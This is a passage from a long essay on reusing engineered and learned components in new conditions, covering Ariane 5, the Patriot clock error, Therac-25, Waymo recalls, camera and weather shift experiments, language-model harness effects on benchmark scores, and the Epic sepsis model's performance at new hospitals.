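The supplier of a learned component can't compile such a declaration by reading the code, because a trained network doesn't state its limits.

The board blamed specification and design errors in the unit's software. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, argued that the real errors came earlier, when the project failed to capture the requirements and environment of Ariane 5 as a whole, and that the software engineers were not at fault. The software shares horizontal velocity with the outside world, so somebody should have listed it explicitly, along with every variable that depends on it. He also proposed that an old design can be reused without new proof if engineers have proved it correct for a problem at least as demanding as the new one.

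The disagreement is partly about labels, since the board also criticised the missing trajectory data, but it affects who should write down the limit. The supplier writes the declaration of limitation, whereas Le Lann puts the main burden on whoever specifies the whole system. His rule is attractive, but it requires a complete statement of both the old problem and the new one, which is difficult to supply for a component that learned its task from examples.

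### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

A component can fail even in its original machine if the machine's use changes. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to investigate, and *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) traced the failure to the way the system handled time.

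Engineers originally designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery would operate for only a few hours at one location, then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army generally kept the batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer converted this count to a real number, but its 24-bit registers made the result slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracy grew in proportion to the running time. It shifted the range gate, the region of sky in which the radar looked for the target, by a distance proportional to both the timing error and the target's speed. GAO gives these figures:

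| Hours of continuous operation | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target was outside the gate after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The longer running time and the faster target compounded each other's effect. The shifts in the table are for a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. For an aircraft at Mach 2, or roughly 670 metres per second, the shift would have been a third as large, and a gate of the same size would have contained the target for about 60 hours.

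On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought this was atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. They saw no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

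The officials had enough information to state a maximum run time in the message. They knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50%, and a shift of 20% in eight hours implies 50% in 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been easy to follow, even in wartime, and following it would probably have prevented this failure. Telling the crew to avoid very long run times was much less useful, since they had no way of knowing whether 100 hours counted as very long.

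### Therac-25

The software on Ariane 5 and at Dhahran exceeded one of its own limits. The Therac-25 accidents show that reused software can also become dangerous because the new machine doesn't catch errors that the old one did. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the software's history through two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

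The Therac-6 and Therac-20 were older accelerators to which the makers had added a computer for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its own safety features. The Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided to leave out some of these protections. It reused the Therac-6's program structure and some of its subroutines, along with some routines from the Therac-20.

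After the accidents, the Therac-20's software was found to have related faults. They had injured nobody because the hardware interlocks stopped the machine from acting on them. Years of safe use of the Therac-20 were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but little evidence of how safe the software would be alone. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared routines until someone found one of the Therac-25's bugs in the Therac-20.

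AECL's March 1983 safety analysis assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It still assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification. The figure seems to cover only hardware failures, but a reader could easily take it to include software errors too.

Useful documentation for the old code would have stated that the code's good safety record depended on independent interlocks. Safety standards call such a condition on the host system an assumption of use. It is hard to know whether AECL would have acted on one, since the company had deliberately chosen to rely more on software.

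The evidence on the Therac-25 is weaker than the evidence on Ariane. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. She and Turner worked from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence, and could not obtain details of AECL's software development or quality control. They claim only that reuse may explain some of the software's problems, and they warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. The software also had coding errors, including faults in the timing of tasks that shared memory. Leveson and Turner consider this unusual because, in most computer-related accidents, the errors were in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions.

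### Learned components in recent investigations

Few official findings attribute the failure of a learned component to changed conditions. The closest recent case involves the robotaxi company Waymo, which had changed the software around an existing feature. In late 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

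Waymo's driving software already had a feature to stop its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved it on, which it had not done before. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated every vehicle by 17 November.

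An old feature behaved badly when a neighbouring part changed, as one would expect when a host system changes. But this account comes from the manufacturer, and the filing does not identify which parts of the software are learned. The explanation may also be incomplete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the regulator had opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying in its filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the fix. The regulator still has to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

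A person contributed to at least one of these incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A local factor may also have contributed. Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) reports that the company met with the Austin school district to review data collection on light patterns, but this doesn't establish that Austin's buses were the cause.

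NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not attribute Waymo's flooding accidents in San Antonio to the move to a new city, although they happened soon after Waymo began operating there in February 2026. In April, floodwater stranded one of its empty cars and swept another into a creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported. In the recall report, Waymo states that the second car detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. The field for the cause is blank, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the software's approved scope of operation to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads, in effect adding a validity limit after the accident.

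NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars entered motorway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because the software failed to recognise the zones. Waymo does not report whether these zones differed from the ones it had used for development.

The small number of findings is poor evidence that such failures are rare. Recall filings describe a defect and its remedy, but don't have to trace a component's history. The cause may also be harder to establish for a learned component than it was for Ariane, where the board could identify one unprotected conversion. An engineer who reproduces a missed construction zone has shown that the software fails there. To attribute the failure to the new site, the engineer must also show that the same software succeeds on comparable scenes from the old one.

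### Mechanisms and rates

An investigation can establish very firmly how a failure happened. After flight 501, engineers simulated the unit's software with the rocket's actual trajectory and reproduced the chain of events. Data in the recovered units' memory matched the result. For Patriot, GAO's investigators checked the relevant program code and repeated the key calculations. One such case is enough to refute the claim that successful use in one system validates a component for the next.

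Accident investigations can't show how often reuse fails, because they start from accidents. Suppose there are three known failures. The failure rate was 10% if engineers reused comparable components in 30 projects, but 0.01% if they did so in 30,000, and the three accident reports could be identical in both cases. Lions and his colleagues observed that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures, few of which would lead to a public inquiry.

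For the same reason, accident reports can't show how many failures a declaration of limitation would prevent. They also make the decisive condition look more obvious than it was. After flight 501, it was clear that horizontal velocity mattered, but a supplier writing a declaration beforehand has to choose among many conditions that might matter. Measuring how much each one matters requires testing a fixed component under deliberately varied conditions and counting both successes and failures.

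## Controlled experiments that move a fixed model to new conditions

In the basic experiment, researchers train a model, leave it unchanged, alter one condition and score the model again. Much of the recent work concerns road vehicles, since carmakers would like to use one perception model in many different cars.

### A lower camera on the same car

In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) came close to the ideal design by using a simulator. They put two sets of six cameras on the same simulated vehicle, one positioned as on an SUV and the other closer together and 50 cm lower, as on a subcompact. Both sets recorded the same 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes at the same moments, so the traffic, light and weather were identical. The researchers then trained six kinds of object detector on images from each set and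 tested them on both.

The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure from 0 to 100. A detector gets a high score if it finds most objects of each type, locates them accurately and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | SUV model on SUV images | SUV model on subcompact images | Subcompact model on subcompact images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 50.8 | 61.1 |
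| BEVFormer-S | 59.5 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 17.3 | 52.7 |
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 29.4 | 41.9 |

StreamPETR's score fell by 40.2 points on the subcompact's images. About 35 of those points come from reusing a model trained for another car. The other 5 or so come from the subcompact's harder view, since even a StreamPETR model trained for the subcompact scored only 52.7. The view is probably harder because other vehicles hide more of the scene from a lower camera. An integrator deciding whether the component is good enough needs the total drop. The 35 points give a rough idea of how much retraining could recover.

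The losses ranged from 7.8 to 35.4 points relative to a model trained for the subcompact. The average loss over both directions of transfer was 19.6 points. Moving a model from the subcompact to the SUV reduced performance about as much as the reverse, so neither camera position was simply better for training.

Embacher and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to how they handle geometry. BEVFormer keeps a fixed grid of positions around the car and uses the known camera positions to find the matching part of each image. PETR and StreamPETR update their estimates of object positions through learned steps that seem to overfit the training cameras. This explanation is plausible, but the six detectors also differ in other ways. StreamPETR's respectable score on the SUV did not reveal how poorly it would perform on the subcompact, where its average error in locating the objects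 it detected was 1.22 m, against 0.61 m for the version trained for that car.

### Other sensor layouts

Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, replayed identical simulated scenes through 14 camera layouts, or rigs. Five rigs each changed one feature of an eight-camera base rig: camera position, camera angle, field of view, or number of cameras (one rig had more and one had fewer). Three of the four detectors they tested lost nearly all of their score when the field of view differed from the one in training.

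They also tried to predict which moves would be hard from the geometry alone. Their measure pairs up the cameras of two rigs and calculates

distance = α × average difference between paired cameras + (1 − α) × (difference in camera count ÷ larger camera count)

where the difference between two cameras is a weighted sum of their differences in position, angle and field of view. They fitted α and the weights on the single-feature rigs, then ranked moves between other rigs by expected difficulty. For three of the detectors, the rank correlation with the actual losses was between 0.72 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For the fourth it was only 0.10.

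An integrator could calculate this distance before recording any images. But it predicts the order of the losses better than their size, and the features that matter depend on the detector. Leaving out field of view reduced the correlation from about 0.72 to 0.33 for two detectors, while for PETR camera position mattered most. The detectors were also weak, averaging between 9 and 16 mAP out of 100 even on the rigs they trained on, so a detector good enough for a real car may not show the same losses.

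Simulated cameras leave out many properties of real sensors, and the effect may be larger for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *3DLabelProp* (2025) reports that differences between sensors are far larger for lidar than for cameras, and that two lidars scanning the same scene at the same time produced noticeably different clouds. How a sensor is mounted also matters. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition with a track for unfamiliar lidar placements, lists small errors in a sensor's recorded position as a cause of systematic errors in locating objects.

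The sensor's effect is harder to isolate in real data. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a lidar detector trained on one public driving dataset did much worse on another, and attributes this to the different lidars. But Embacher and colleagues point out that the surroundings also differ between datasets.

In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) reduced this problem by collecting data from a robotaxi and a self-driving bus in the same region of Japan and labelling both datasets by the same rules. The taxi had its main lidar on the roof, while the bus had lidars at the front, rear and front corners. They collected about 21,000 frames from the taxi and 13,000 from the bus. A detector trained on the taxi data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the bus data.

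The loss varied widely across object types. The taxi detector scored only 36.4 on buses, whereas a detector trained on both vehicles' data scored 86.6. On pedestrians it scored 65.0, slightly better than the jointly trained detector's 63.9. An integrator who only needed to detect pedestrians would have had little to worry about in this move, but the average does not show this.

Adapting the detector took relatively little data. Further training on a tenth of the bus data raised the taxi detector's score on the bus to 61.8, almost matching the detector trained on all of the bus data. However, the labels had to be good. When Tanaka and colleagues used labels generated by another model instead, the score was 52.0.

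### Weather and light

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images and tested them on 490 images with fog, 1,661 with rain, 496 with snow and 487 taken at night. They scored the detectors with a version of mAP that counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. The losses below are percentages of each detector's clear-day score, so they are not comparable with the losses in points above.

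| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

These averages give equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people. The night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the figures for those types are rough. The same images contained 829 people, and the results for people are directly relevant to the freight-yard truck. YOLO11m, the best detector on clear days, found 55% of the people by day and 36% at night. About the same share of its person detections were correct, 75% by day and 74% at night.

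Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores matched how often their detections were correct. For the three YOLO detectors the match remained close in all conditions, which the researchers treat as a sign of reliability. But people the detector misses get no confidence score, so a detector can be well calibrated at night and still miss nearly two people in three.

YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days, which the table shows as zero because the researchers count any improvement as no loss. This is more likely because the fog images were easier in some other way than because fog helps. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so the places, cameras and traffic probably changed along with the weather. The design therefore can't establish Mahin and colleagues' claim that the environment alone caused the losses. Testing the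 same detectors on labelled clear-weather images from the same dataset as the bad-weather images would help.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, argue that real recordings can't isolate fog, because it arrives together with changes in light and traffic and at a density nobody chose. They therefore simulated 666 driving scenes, half by day and half at night, and produced each one in clear air and at three densities of fog. For the camera images they used a standard optical model:

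observed brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object in metres and β describes the density of the fog. In the densest fog tested, β is about 0.06 and the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, is 50 m. An object 10 m away keeps 55% of its contrast, but one 25 m away keeps only 22%. The truck must detect people from further away than the robot does, so the same fog would be harder for its detector. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) likewise reports that bad conditions had a greater effect on more distant objects, and that poor light had the greatest effect overall.

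### New streets

A model can also depend on the places where its supplier collected the training data. In NAVSIMv1, a widely used benchmark for driving software, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller measured how much this overlap helps planners in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). They re-split the data so that training and test areas hardly overlapped, trained a second version of each planner on the new split, and compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the original had often trained on other drives down the same streets.

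The planners choose a path for the car. Their scores, out of 100, depend on staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress.

| Planner | Streets mostly seen in training | New streets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other sensors for its surroundings) | 64.3 | 62.8 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points gives a rough idea of how much of the planners' losses is due to other differences between the training sets. Two other results also suggest that the planners memorised places. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, but 0.7 points elsewhere. The original versions of two planners predicted roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as visible ones.

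Most of the loss of a few points came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by 1.4 points. A safety engineer would care much more about the near-doubling of zero scores than about the average.

The experiment also shows why the test scenes must stay the same. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on the test set from its own data split, the three planners with sensors lost only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The two test sets differ in difficulty and mix of cities, and these differences hid most of the effect.

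How much memorised places matter is still disputed. In an earlier experiment that Poh and colleagues cite, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The experiments used different planners and different types of scene, so the results don't necessarily conflict. It is safer for an integrator to assume that a planner will score somewhat lower on new streets than on familiar ones.

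### Whether the old score predicts the new one

Integrators often choose the component with the best qualification score and hope it will also be the best in the new setting. Fairly good evidence supports this habit. An important resource for testing it was *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its datasets include wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

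Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on parts of WILDS and on variants of standard image collections. Models with higher accuracy under the original conditions usually had higher accuracy under the new ones, and the relationship was strong across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. Such a relationship can be used to predict a model's accuracy under new conditions. If models that scored 70%, 80% and 90% on the old test scored 50%, 60% and 70% on the new one, a model that scored 85% on the old test would probably score about 65% on the new one. Someone first has to test a few models under the new conditions, however, because the old scores alone don't show how much accuracy drops.

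The relationship also applies to models of widely different quality. It is little help in distinguishing models that are nearly equal, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50, so old scores are more useful for rejecting a clearly inferior component than for choosing between two good ones.

Miller and colleagues themselves found a weaker correlation between accuracy in the old and new conditions for some artificial image distortions and for the tissue slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can learn to rely on, can make the correlation negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found negative correlations in real data too, and concludes that simply assuming a positive one is unwise.

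The vehicle experiments show both patterns. In Mahin and colleagues' weather tests, the order of the five detectors changed by only one swap between neighbours. In Embacher and colleagues' camera tests, StreamPETR was 13 points better than BEVDet on the SUV and 12 points worse on the subcompact. Each experiment tested only five or six detectors, so this evidence is only suggestive, but an integrator who used the SUV scores to pick StreamPETR over BEVDet for the subcompact would have made a serious mistake.

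One partial check needs no labels from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a similar pattern in how often pairs of models give the same answer. When agreement under the old conditions predicts agreement under the new ones, accuracy tends to follow a line too. An integrator with several candidate models could run them on unlabelled yard images and check whether their agreement follows this pattern. This requires access to several models, which a supplier who sells a single sealed component may not provide.

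### Language models and their harness

A language model usually runs inside software called a harness, which supplies its prompts and tools and controls what it can remember. An integrator who moves a model into a new product usually gives it a new harness, and this can greatly change the model's performance even though its weights stay the same.

The clearest recent example is from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules. In September 2026 its organisers tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for models from every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores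 for different settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest scores in each harness, but they come from different effort settings. The difference between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter without extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. According to ARC Prize, the Standard results allow a comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter results show what a model can do with the memory features designed for it.

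*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the general finding hard to doubt.

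Readers can easily overlook the harness when comparing scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says news coverage, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best result was 62.7%. Astra was still much better, but the published comparison exaggerated the difference between the models.

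Giving a model tools can also change what needs to be tested. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, where it could run its own code, Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. Testing the model's answers in a chat window would not have covered that code. Similarly, a tester can check whether a model declines a harmful request in a chat by reading its reply. If the model has tools, the tester also has to check what the tools did, because the model may have carried out part of the task before it declined.

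Researchers testing other changes to a language model need to check whether its weights stay fixed. If an integrator uses an English-tested model in another language, the weights stay the same, and the researcher can translate the test requests and compare the answers. The translations need checking too, because a badly worded request may look like a failure of the model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, changes the weights, as does compression, which usually stores them with less precision to save memory. After either change, the old results need checking again, as with a retrained detector.

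The natural test is to run the original and altered models on the same requests and count the individual answers that changed. Suppose both models refuse 950 of 1,000 requests that they should refuse. The altered model might still answer 30 requests that the original refused, and refuse 30 that the original answered. If most of the 30 new failures concerned medicines, a pharmacy should not rely on the unchanged total, even if nobody intended the alteration to affect refusals.

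### Whether more varied training helps

Several of the experiments support training on more varied data from the start to reduce these losses. When Tanaka and colleagues trained one detector on data from both vehicles, its score rose from 58.6 to 63.3 on the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus. The combined dataset was also larger, so some of the gain may be due to quantity rather than variety. Panwar and colleagues isolated the effect of variety better by mixing fog densities without adding data, and detection still improved.

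Embacher and colleagues created the variety artificially. They built 3D reconstructions from the SUV's images, generated the views a subcompact's cameras would have had, and trained new detectors on these views. This reduced the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8. StreamPETR gained 27.5 points, while BEVDet, which had lost 12.5, gained almost nothing.

These successes mostly involved conditions included in training. Results for conditions outside training are less encouraging. Bader and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of six rigs, keeping the total amount of data the same as for one rig, and tested it on three others. Its scores were 38%, 48% and 71% below those of detectors trained on the target rigs. Training on the mixture improved average performance on unfamiliar rigs, but it did no better than training on the most transferable single rigs.

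Combining datasets can even make a detector worse. Tanaka and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained one lidar detector on several public datasets. It scored 6.4 on one of them, the Waymo Open Dataset, while a detector trained on that dataset alone scored 40.2. The public datasets label objects by different rules, whereas Tanaka and colleagues used one set of rules for both vehicles, and this may explain much of the difference.

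Training one model for all conditions is also not always best. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes separate models for five levels of simulated fog. In the heaviest fog, the specialised model raised the share of objects detected from 7.6% to 23.2%, but still missed more than three-quarters of them. A car using this approach would also need to judge the fog correctly to select the right model.

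So an integrator can learn little from the amount of training data. The 2022 work on inverse correlations makes the related point that collecting more data in the same way preserves its biases, and it cites evidence that the image model CLIP owes its robustness more to the distribution of its training data than to the amount. For the truck, a million more pavement images from a height of 1 m would probably help less than a few thousand from the yard.

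### When several conditions change together

Changing one condition at a time makes it possible to identify a cause, but moving a model in practice usually changes several at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined such combined changes using more than 100,000 models and 168 pairs of old and new conditions. Several simultaneous changes usually reduced performance more than a single one. Models that coped better with one kind of change tended to cope better with others, and simple alterations to the training images worked best overall among the 26 methods compared.

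The combined loss from several changes in conditions is difficult to predict from the loss each causes separately. In the Astra results, for example, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter, so an estimate based on either harness alone would have been badly wrong for the other.

The truck could have the same problem. Suppose the person detector misses 2% of people by day from a height of 1 m, 4% at night from the same height, and 3% by day from 2.5 m. At night from 2.5 m, it could miss 30%, far more than the 6% expected from multiplying the two separate effects (2% × 2 × 1.5). From 1 m at night, a person's head and shoulders may stand out against lights above the horizon, and from 2.5 m by day, the tarmac behind them is bright. Only the combination of night and a high camera puts a whole body in dark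 clothing against dark ground. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 729,000 tests. An integrator can avoid most of that work by testing only the combinations the new system will operate under, but the supplier can't choose those combinations without knowing the system.

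Most of these experiments also use recorded or simulated scenes that don't react to the component. If a planner in Poh and colleagues' tests chose a path off the road, the next scene was the same as if it had stayed on. The detectors in the camera and weather experiments didn't control a vehicle, so their scores can't show whether a late detection would have left enough room to brake. The experiments also leave out the people who work with the component. In a real yard, a supervisor may learn to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms, so that its accuracy on the remaining alarms hardly matters.

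## Field studies of models deployed at new sites

When a hospital installs a model developed elsewhere, the patients, staff and equipment all change at once, so field studies can't isolate causes as well as the camera and fog experiments did. But they include the people those experiments left out, such as nurses who answer alerts and doctors who start treatment before any alert arrives.

Much of the best evidence concerns two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Both come from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Several times an hour, each model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital sets the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare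 Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals then adopted it.

### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of version 1 of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, meaning the model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't in only 63% of pairs. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

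The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model then missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. It flagged about 6,970 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. Most of those 843 patients received antibiotics promptly anyway. The 183 who did not amount to one for every 38 flagged stays.

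Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before use. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. Epic's point about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, though the model would have missed even more cases. But the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the 0.63.

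### Which patients count as septic, and from when

Epic and the Michigan team used different criteria to decide from hospital records who had sepsis and when it began. Singh explained that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

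Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They tested version 1 on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, keeping the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed. They changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases found | Flagged stays with sepsis |
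| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also preceded any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test) came before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. An alert at that point is accurate but gives the doctor little new information.

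Earlier prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. To gauge this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. When they excluded scores after the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So having less information probably explains a good part of Epic's drop, and reliance on clinicians' actions probably explains some of the rest.

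The gap between Epic's figures and the original Michigan result was 0.13 to 0.20. Counting late scores raised the AUROC at Michigan by 0.25, so a difference in timing could account for the whole gap. Differences between hospitals could also account for it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran version 1 at four health systems under a single definition and got AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Scoring Michigan's patients by Epic's original definition would have shown how much each cause contributed, but none of these researchers did so.

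Under any of these explanations, the model's performance at Michigan was a failure for a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors act. It is less clear that the model did worse at Michigan than at the hospitals where Epic developed it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's statement that customers could find accuracy measurements and information on the training on its website. A range of 0.76 to 0.83 is of limited use to a customer who doesn't also know which patients counted as septic and when each prediction had to be made.

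### Nine hospitals in one network

A later study compared version 1 across nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital:

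| Hospital | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
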